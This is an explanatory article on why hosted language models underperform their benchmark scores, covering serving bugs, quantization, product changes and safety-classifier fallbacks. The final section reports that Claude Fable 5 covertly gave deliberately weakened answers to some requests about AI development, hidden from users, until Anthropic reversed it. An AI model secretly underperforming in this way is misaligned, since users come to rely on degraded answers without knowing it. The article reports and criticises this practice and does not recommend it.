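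The strictest measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, or 16 out of 16. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on this measure. The table shows their results, along with those of a low-effort run of the top model and of the lowest-ranked of the 18 models.

| Model and reasoning effort | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
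|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, extra high | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

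Models changing their answers explains only part of the drop to 86%. For the five best models, asking the same question four times lowers the score by less than 2 points. Most of the drop comes from also requiring success on four different questions, which any model with a few persistent weaknesses will sometimes fail. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

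At extra-high effort, GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the consistent model in the invented example. If it had a 97.8% chance on every question, it would get four out of four about 91.5% of the time and complete about 70% of families. It actually gets four out of four 97.5% of the time and completes 92.4% of families, because it fails on the same few questions nearly every time. At low effort, it still solves as many questions at least once, but it is right every time on noticeably fewer. A customer who chooses lower effort may therefore lose more dependability than the single-try score suggests.

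More reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-out-of-16 score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers.

These scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. People also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right on a single attempt. The researchers didn't test how often a person would get all 16 right.

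Among the 12 best models, most families of four question variants with any failure had only one question that the model failed, and it answered the other three correctly on all six tries. So a user who rewords a request that has always worked, or changes a minor detail in it, may suspect that the model has become worse after hitting a persistent failure that has existed since its release.

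## How can the software and hardware that run a model lower its scores?

Ordinary rounding differences change individual answers but barely change the average score. Some faults in serving software lower the average because they damage the model's input, cut off its output or prevent it from choosing good tokens. These faults can arise at any step, as the software turns the conversation into a prompt, sends it to a server, computes probabilities from the stored weights, chooses tokens and interprets the result.

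### The chat template

Developers train conversational language models on text in which special markers show where each speaker's turn starts and ends. A *chat template* is a small program, published with the weights, that puts a list of messages into this format. If the serving software applies the template wrongly, the model gets a prompt unlike those it was trained on, and the customer, who sent a normal request, gets no error message.

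vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the vLLM serving program. K2's strength is *tool calls*, in which the model writes an instruction in a fixed format, such as a web search with its search terms, and the surrounding program carries it out. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM produced 218.

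Most of the loss came from a missing marker that should end K2's prompts and open the assistant's turn. An option in K2's template adds this marker. As a security precaution, vLLM passes on only the options that a template explicitly declares, and it silently dropped this one because K2's template didn't declare it. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model often continued with plain text instead of replying. The engineer found the cause by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level interface that applies no template, which eliminated most of the failures.

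Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A message containing a tool call may have no ordinary text, and vLLM converted the empty text into a list. The template wasn't written to handle a list, so it pasted the programming code for the list into the prompt. Moonshot fixed both problems by editing the files published with the weights, without changing the weights.

### Context and output limits

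A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. If it reaches the server's output limit first, the benchmark program marks the question wrong. Hard questions usually take the most reasoning, so a low limit lowers scores most on hard tests.

Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, so it dropped several providers with lower token limits from the comparison. Other providers advertised a high enough limit but cut replies off before they reached it. A few returned empty or unfinished replies without reaching any limit.

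In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares providers' endpoints with its own installation of the same weights. One of the index's three tests, HLE-250, has 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. On this test, the endpoints with the tightest output limits for GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored at most half as high as Artificial Analysis's own installation.

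Limits on input length can also lower scores. Another test in the index gives the model about 100,000 tokens of documents with each question. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints had restricted context windows that cut off part of this material, so the model had to answer without it.

The software can also lose a setting. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, the model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting didn't arrive correctly. Output length is an easily checked clue to such problems. Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference.

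### How quantization works

A provider also has to decide how precisely to store the weights. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Quantization* means storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and money, and it usually makes generating each token faster.

A common method divides the weights into groups of 128 and replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With b bits there are 2^b values, so the distance between neighbours is

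(largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1).

If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the distance between neighboring rounded values is about 0.006 at 8 bits, 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.5 at 2 bits. A weight of 0.43 becomes 0.4 at 4 bits and 0.2 at 2 bits. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ improve on plain rounding by using sample text to reduce the errors that most affect the model's output.

Rounding errors in a model's weights are the same on every request, so repeating a question averages out the effects of random sampling but not the effects of these errors.

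### What quantization costs

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic measurements, covering 76 quantized versions of open-weight models on 11 benchmarks. It measures how much of the original model's above-chance score each version kept. For example, on a test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%, a model that fell from 85% to 70% would keep 75% of its above-chance score, because (70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.75. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3, quantized with GPTQ.

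| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.1% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

Quantizing a model to 8 bits causes no noticeable loss in its scores, but at 2 bits it loses almost all of its performance. Between those levels, the loss depends heavily on the method. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered scores by a median of 43.7 points with plain rounding but only 5.9 with SPQR, the best method in the study. The loss also depends on the kind of task. At 3 bits, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights kept 89.5% of its performance on commonsense questions but about 77% on knowledge and reasoning.

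*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results in earlier work on reasoning models. With a good method, 8-bit quantization, or 4-bit quantization of the weights alone, usually lowers scores by 1% or less. Scores fell up to four times as much on the hardest mathematics problems as on the easiest. The study also quantized the *KV cache*, a server's saved work on earlier text, and found that 4 bits were nearly enough to preserve scores.

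Quantization can lower a model's scores much more on some tests than on others. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model quantized to 3 bits with AWQ. The model's average on three general tests fell only from 63.7% to 60.3%, but its score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, fell from 76.7% to 20.0%. A provider that checked only the general tests would have missed nearly all of the damage. At 4 bits with the same method, the model scored 80.0% on AIME, one question better than the original, but differences of a few points on such small tests mean little.

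Quantization can also make a model's reasoning longer. In the 3-bit example, average reasoning on short programming tasks grew from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600, while accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. At 4 bits, methods better than plain rounding lengthened reasoning by an average of 4% to 14%. Liu and colleagues found no lengthening where the loss of accuracy was small, so the effect at 4 bits may depend on the model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that at 2 bits, models more often repeat themselves in loops and use up their token budget, and that this is much more common at 8 billion weights than at 32 billion. A provider that combines aggressive quantization with a low output limit may therefore cut off answers that the original model would have finished within the limit.

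Quantization can also lower scores on tasks with long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found average losses below 1 point at 8 bits and between 1.8 and 6.9 points at 4 bits, depending on the method. Losses grew with the length of the input and were up to five times larger in other languages than in English. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights lost 59% on a multilingual retrieval test. A Qwen model of similar size, quantized with the same method, improved slightly on that test, so a single figure for the loss at 4 bits could not have predicted both results.

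The usual loss is probably small for the large models that most customers use. *QuantClaw* (2026) reports a drop of less than 2% for models above 200 billion weights when they ran as agents in a 4-bit format.

But an agent's final score can hide changes in how it uses tools. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) ran 456 simulated customer service cases with a 16-bit model and its 4-bit version. The overall scores were about the same, but the share of tool calls that named a nonexistent tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls in each case, which left the model room to recover. A customer whose program stops at the first invalid call would have noticed the difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also found that quantization had little effect on accuracy in programming, but one model, Devstral, tried to use its tool about half as often after 4-bit quantization with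 GPTQ.

A provider that advertises 4-bit weights may not have lowered the model's precision. Moonshot AI releases *Kimi K2.6* in a 4-bit format, and most of gpt-oss-120b's original weights are also 4-bit. For these models, a 4-bit endpoint runs the same weights that produced the reported score.

### Three faults at Anthropic

The best-documented case of a large service getting worse without any change to the model's weights is from August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces users' complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults. Anthropic ran its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sold access to the models through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and the faults affected these services very unevenly.

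**Misrouted requests.** Starting August 5, Anthropic's system misrouted some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests affected never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

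The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. In the earlier invented example, a user who repeated a failed request nearly always reached a healthy server. With sticky routing, a user could get poor answers for a whole session while colleagues saw nothing wrong. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. It reached Anthropic's own services and Google Cloud by September 16 and was still being rolled out to Bedrock when the postmortem appeared.

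**Stray characters.** On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company now tests for unexpected characters before deployment.

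**A missing top token.** The last fault, which had a longer history, was in the step that chooses a token. Before choosing at random, the software discards very improbable tokens. In *top-p sampling*, it keeps tokens from the most probable down, until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Ranking the tokens this way is awkward when a model is spread over tens of chips.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format (bf16), but the TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers (fp32). The compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, therefore converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. The most probable token could then differ between steps.

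Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4012 and token B has 0.4005. At 32 bits, A ranks higher. In bf16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, both round to 0.4004, so a step that uses bf16 may break the tie by ranking B first. When the software combines these conflicting results, it can drop A from the tokens it chooses among.

Anthropic first added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both August 25 and 26), it deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and it removed the workaround, which it considered no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, this one in the compiler. To save time, the software used an *approximate top-k* operation, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable ones. Those mistakes should be harmless, but the compiler bug sometimes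 made the operation return completely wrong results and leave out the most probable token.

The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its appearance could also depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests, though it couldn't reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4. Anthropic reversed the change for all three models and switched to an exact search, accepting a small loss of speed.

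### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers spot-check the results, and released changes to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A benchmark can easily miss a fault like the routing error. Anthropic did not say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose they were 20 points less accurate. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 points, far less than the chance variation between runs. The drop would reach 3.2 points only in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted.

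Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, as Anthropic notes. A coding agent that writes a stray character gets an error message, corrects the line and passes the test. The benchmark counts this as a success, even though the session was slower and clumsier for the user. The token-selection bug also depended on batch size, so a test on a server with a different load might never have triggered it.

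The complaints were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't connect them with that day's apparently routine load-balancing change. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made examples of the faults harder to find. Anthropic has since promised evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and continuous tests on the systems that serve customers.

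### Reading tool calls

After the model has chosen its tokens, software still has to recognise any tool calls and pass them on. This step also caused problems for Kimi K2, which labels each call with an ID such as "functions.search:2". If the earlier conversation contained IDs in another format, K2 sometimes copied that format and wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser required a full stop in the ID, so it discarded these otherwise valid calls. Moonshot's own API avoids the problem by renaming old IDs before the model receives them.

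After the template fixes, K2 on vLLM made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Many of the rest named tools that weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from choosing tokens that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's near-perfect record therefore depended partly on its serving software, and downloading the weights wasn't enough to reproduce it.

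Moonshot uses the same 4,000 requests to check other companies that serve its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures whether a provider's endpoint makes tool calls on the same requests as the official API, and whether the calls are valid. The first measure is an F1 score. If P is the share of the provider's tool calls that the official API also made, and R is the share of the official API's calls that the provider also made, then

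F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Because K2's choices are partly random, even a perfect installation wouldn't score 100%. When Moonshot compared repeated runs of its own API, the average was 84% for the September 2025 version of K2, so it accepts anything above 80%. These are some of the results for that version from November 15, 2025:

| Service | Agreement with official API (F1) | Tool calls made | Valid calls |
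|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM, self-hosted | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| SGLang, self-hosted | at least 80% | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Groq's calls were all valid but often came on different requests from Moonshot's. Together's calls mostly came on the same requests as Moonshot's, but many were invalid. Together and three other providers had 72% to 73% valid calls, almost the same as the open-source SGLang program, which suggests that they were running standard software without anything like the Enforcer. Their low figures are therefore poor evidence of secret quantization. On the K2 Thinking model, the provider Chutes made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 from the official API.

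Moonshot competes with these providers, so it has an interest in making its own API look good, and the test treats that API as correct by definition. But Moonshot publishes the testing program and half of the requests, so providers can check the results.

Its 2026 successor, described in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, covers more kinds of fault. Moonshot had found that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark results users reported, so the new program first checks whether an endpoint enforces the correct settings. It then tests image input, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers, which can expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot reports widespread differences between its official API and other providers.

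### How much providers differ

In August 2025, days after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis ran AIME 2025 on the model 32 times through each hosting provider. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that six providers had a median score of 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. The median was 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI, which sells compressed models.

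A Microsoft engineer soon explained the result. Azure's servers ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even though the testers had asked for high. Microsoft updated the software, and by August 20 Azure had also reached 93.3%.

A year later, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives a different ranking. The last column below shows results from the newer index, which averages scores on tool use, hard questions and long documents, as a percentage of the reference installation's result. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the AIME scores.

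| Provider | AIME 2025, first results | AIME 2025, August 20, 2025 | Accuracy index, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% | 78% |

Most of the 15 providers in the latest results are close to the reference. A score can exceed 100% because the provider's runs and the reference runs both vary by chance. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the tests overrepresent difficult questions and long or complicated tool use, where serving faults show up most. A customer with short, simple requests would therefore probably lose less than 22% on Vertex.

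Price is a poor guide to accuracy. CoreWeave's endpoint, the cheapest per task, matched the reference, while Cerebras's, the most expensive, scored 92%. Cerebras's customers are paying for speed, and its endpoint was by far the fastest.

How much a score drops depends on the model as well as the provider. Artificial Analysis found in August 2026 that most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference. Epoch AI's tests in late 2025, which averaged four runs of GPQA-Diamond per provider, found noticeably more problems with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the established Qwen3. New models often need new templates, parsers and settings, and providers fix the bugs over the following weeks. Benchmark scores from a model's first days, which attract the most attention, are therefore the least reliable.

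### Savings, mistakes and failed requests

Some providers deliberately accept lower accuracy to save money or time. CompactifAI openly sells compressed models, although Willison cites a press release promising that they would "retain original accuracy". Low output limits and short context windows also save resources, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a limit was a business decision or a forgotten default.

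Azure's outdated software and the Kimi K2 template faults were plain mistakes. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and its detailed account of the three faults supports that. However, it deliberately chose the approximate search to gain speed, believing that quality would not suffer, and the compiler bug made that belief wrong. Users who noticed a decline that summer were right, but those who concluded that Anthropic was secretly saving money had no good evidence.

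Other low scores come from requests that never got an answer. In Epoch AI's tests, which marked lasting failures as wrong, several providers refused requests because the tester had sent too many, and a few replies ran past the ten-minute time limit. If a model answers a share a of questions correctly when it replies, and a share f of requests fail for good, the score under this rule is

a × (1 − f).

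A model with 80% accuracy and 10% failed requests scores 72%, though every answer it gives is as good as before.

An endpoint can be accurate but unreliable. In the autumn 2026 results, DeepInfra's gpt-oss-120b endpoint had 98% of the reference accuracy, but 31.6% of requests in the speed tests failed with an error, a refusal or a timeout. If failures were independent, three retries would leave only about 1% of requests without an answer (0.316^4). But refusals for sending too many requests tend to come in clusters, so an immediate retry often fails for the same reason. A tester who waits before retrying may therefore find no gap from the reference score, even though the endpoint is of little use to a customer who needs an answer within seconds.

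## How can the product around an unchanged model lower its performance?

Most people use a model through a product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, and the product determines much of the model's input. The company can update the product at any time without changing the weights or the serving software. Some of these updates have made a model noticeably worse to work with, while developers who used the same model through its API saw no difference.

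### What a product adds

Suppose a programmer asks a coding tool to fix a bug. The tool puts its own system prompt before the request, which covers things like tone, length and tool use. Its memory rules determine which earlier messages, tool results and reasoning the model sees. It also sets the reasoning effort. Anthropic picks a default level for Claude Code, which the product sends to the API unless the user chooses another, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

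The product may also change which model answers. Separate AI systems called safety *classifiers* check requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request, the product can refuse it or hand it to a less capable model.

Evaluators who test a model through the API make most of these choices themselves, so the published score can stay reproducible while the product gets worse.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

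In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code's answers had become worse. It traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The API was unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
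| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the effort setting easier to see and change, yet most users stayed on medium. A default can evidently lower most people's results even when they can restore the old setting with one command. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 and later gave Opus 4.7 a still higher one.

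The deletion bug came from an attempt to save money and time. After a long enough pause, Anthropic's servers discard their saved work on a conversation, and the next request costs more. Anthropic intended Claude Code to delete the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so there would be less text to process.

Instead, the program repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. OpenAI had found that discarding reasoning was similarly damaging on ARC-AGI-3.

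The bug probably also made sessions use more computation. Each deletion changed the conversation, so the servers could no longer reuse their saved work. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor, on April 16, it added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and found that the length limits lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or give the results of the others, so 3% isn't an estimate of the average loss. The cause of the drop is uncertain, but Anthropic thinks Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter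 on hard problems, so the limits may have cut out useful reasoning.

### Why Anthropic missed the problems

Anthropic had tested the length limits internally for several weeks and found no loss in performance. The 3% drop appeared only when it ran a broader set of evaluations.

The deletion bug was harder to find. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a case that ordinary tests don't cover. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

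The complaints were confusing, as they had been during Anthropic's serving faults of 2025, because the three changes affected different users at different times and looked from outside like one vague decline. From March 26 to April 7, a user could have been affected by both lower effort and missing reasoning. None of the three changes was in effect from April 10 to April 16, so someone who ran a careful comparison on April 12 would have found the product working normally and might have wrongly concluded that other users had imagined the problem.

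Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as customers. It has also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually introduce changes that could lower quality. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

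The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links changes like these to a shortage of computing power across the industry. That is plausible, since lower effort, shorter histories and shorter answers all use less of it. But they also shorten waits and make subscribers' usage limits last longer, which are the reasons Anthropic gives. The published record doesn't show which motive mattered more.

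### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

OpenAI faced a similar accusation in July 2026. Users reported that a hidden effort value for GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from its usual 960 to 128, and many took this as proof that OpenAI had "nerfed" the model, or deliberately weakened it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, denied this and said that experiments had temporarily changed the value.

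The two sides therefore agree that the value changed for a time. Only user reports support the numbers, the share of users affected and any loss of quality, and the Chinese technology site 36Kr spread the story by republishing someone else's article. A drop from 960 to 128 doesn't show how much less the model reasoned, let alone how many more answers were wrong. But lower effort often reduces accuracy, so the users had good reason to ask. An experiment can also give two customers different settings on the same day, which would explain why some noticed a decline and others didn't.

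*The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, in the same weeks, Codex's usable context window for Sol also shrank by 27% without notice, from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. OpenAI advertises 1.05 million tokens for the model. A smaller window forces Codex to summarise a long session sooner, and each summary may omit a detail that the model needs later. Sottiaux reportedly said that the larger window had used up subscribers' allowances faster than intended, and that OpenAI would bring it back.

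Codex also became slower. According to Vaughan, the average time for a full request rose from about 18 seconds to 59 between July 12 and 19, and the slowest tenth of requests took more than 154 seconds, up from about 33. A program with a time limit may count a slow answer as a failure, even if it is as good as a fast one.

On July 12, Sottiaux announced changes to make Sol "more efficient across the board" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described optimisations at every major layer of the company's system. Greater efficiency doesn't have to lower quality. But the effort value, the context window and the serving software all changed within weeks, so a Codex user who got worse results could hardly have known which change caused them.

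OpenAI had confirmed an earlier decline in Codex. According to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by the pseudonymous blogger Editor J, Sottiaux wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI had found and fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5. He didn't describe the issues, and no public report followed, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause lay in the product, the serving software or somewhere else.

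### When another model answers

A product can also lower performance by sending a request to a different model. In February 2026, some Codex users complained that they had selected GPT-5.3-Codex but were getting answers from an older model. One of them, a paying subscriber, turned on detailed logging after noticing that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The log in that user's post, *Ask HN* (2026), shows a February 12 response from "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

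The complaints were at least partly justified. A week earlier, OpenAI had introduced new safeguards in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) because it considered GPT-5.3-Codex unusually capable at cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send risky-looking traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that the monitors might sometimes flag legitimate work.

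When OpenAI wrote that page, it was already rerouting requests, but only a test version of the Codex command-line program told users about a switch. Other versions were due to follow within days, and until then their users had to look in the logs. The checks applied largely to whole accounts, so repeating a request would not have helped a flagged user, but a colleague with another account could have had the same request answered by the newer model. Users whose accounts had lost access could regain it by joining a programme for verified users.

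OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The safeguards also block some harmless requests, so ChatGPT and Codex let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### Claude Fable's fallbacks

Anthropic built this kind of rerouting into Claude Fable 5 from its launch in June 2026. Classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed as well as the less restricted Mythos 5.

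The effect depends on where a customer uses the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers automatically and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable returns a refusal with a reason in the API unless the developer has set up a fallback. A question sent to Fable can therefore get a good answer from Opus in the app but no answer through the API.

The rules for these switches have changed since the launch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, flagged requests about biology and chemistry now go to Opus 5, while those about cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are not passed to another model. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation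 then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so someone who misses the notice may judge Fable by Opus's answers.

Anthropic benchmarked Fable with these safeguards and Mythos without them. The safeguards made almost no difference on two versions of the SWE-bench coding test, where Fable scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro and 95% on SWE-bench Verified, each within half a point of Mythos. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts and scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos.

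Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on that test by itself. If the fallbacks had come at random and Opus had handled those attempts from start to finish, the expected score would have been

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%.

Fable's actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or switching models partway through may have caused some failures. With only 445 attempts, chance could also explain the difference.

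For many other tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's summary gives only a Mythos score. Fable customers should treat these scores as upper estimates, especially in science. Anthropic published no separate Fable result for ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because Fable's classifiers block that task.

Outside evaluators had to decide how to score the blocked requests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a wrong answer. If Fable was about as accurate on the questions it answered as the two models were together, it must have refused about 40% of the test. Yet on Vals AI's overall index, the choice of rule changed Fable's score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

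The same article gives fallback rates of about 8% for the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index and 35% for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Vals AI found refusal rates close to 100% for questions about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions may well be accurate, but it is an average over all customers, so a virologist can learn very little from it about how often Fable will answer.

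### The limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with one more safeguard, against requests for help developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. The launch announcement didn't mention it. Anthropic disclosed it in the 319-page system card, which said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable would still answer flagged requests itself, but less effectively.

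*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even if every affected answer had been useless, the average score across all traffic would have fallen by at most 0.03 points, far too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. But an engineer who builds training systems could have run into the limits many times a day and blamed the model or their own prompts.

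Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic's policy was meant to avoid helping rival developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. Many critics disputed the policy, but keeping it secret caused a separate problem. A user could unknowingly rely on a deliberately weakened answer, whereas after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

Anthropic apologised the day after the launch, telling Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". According to a statement quoted by Willison, it then made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. The abandoned method had made the model worse on chosen topics without changing its weights. The revised system card describes that method as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

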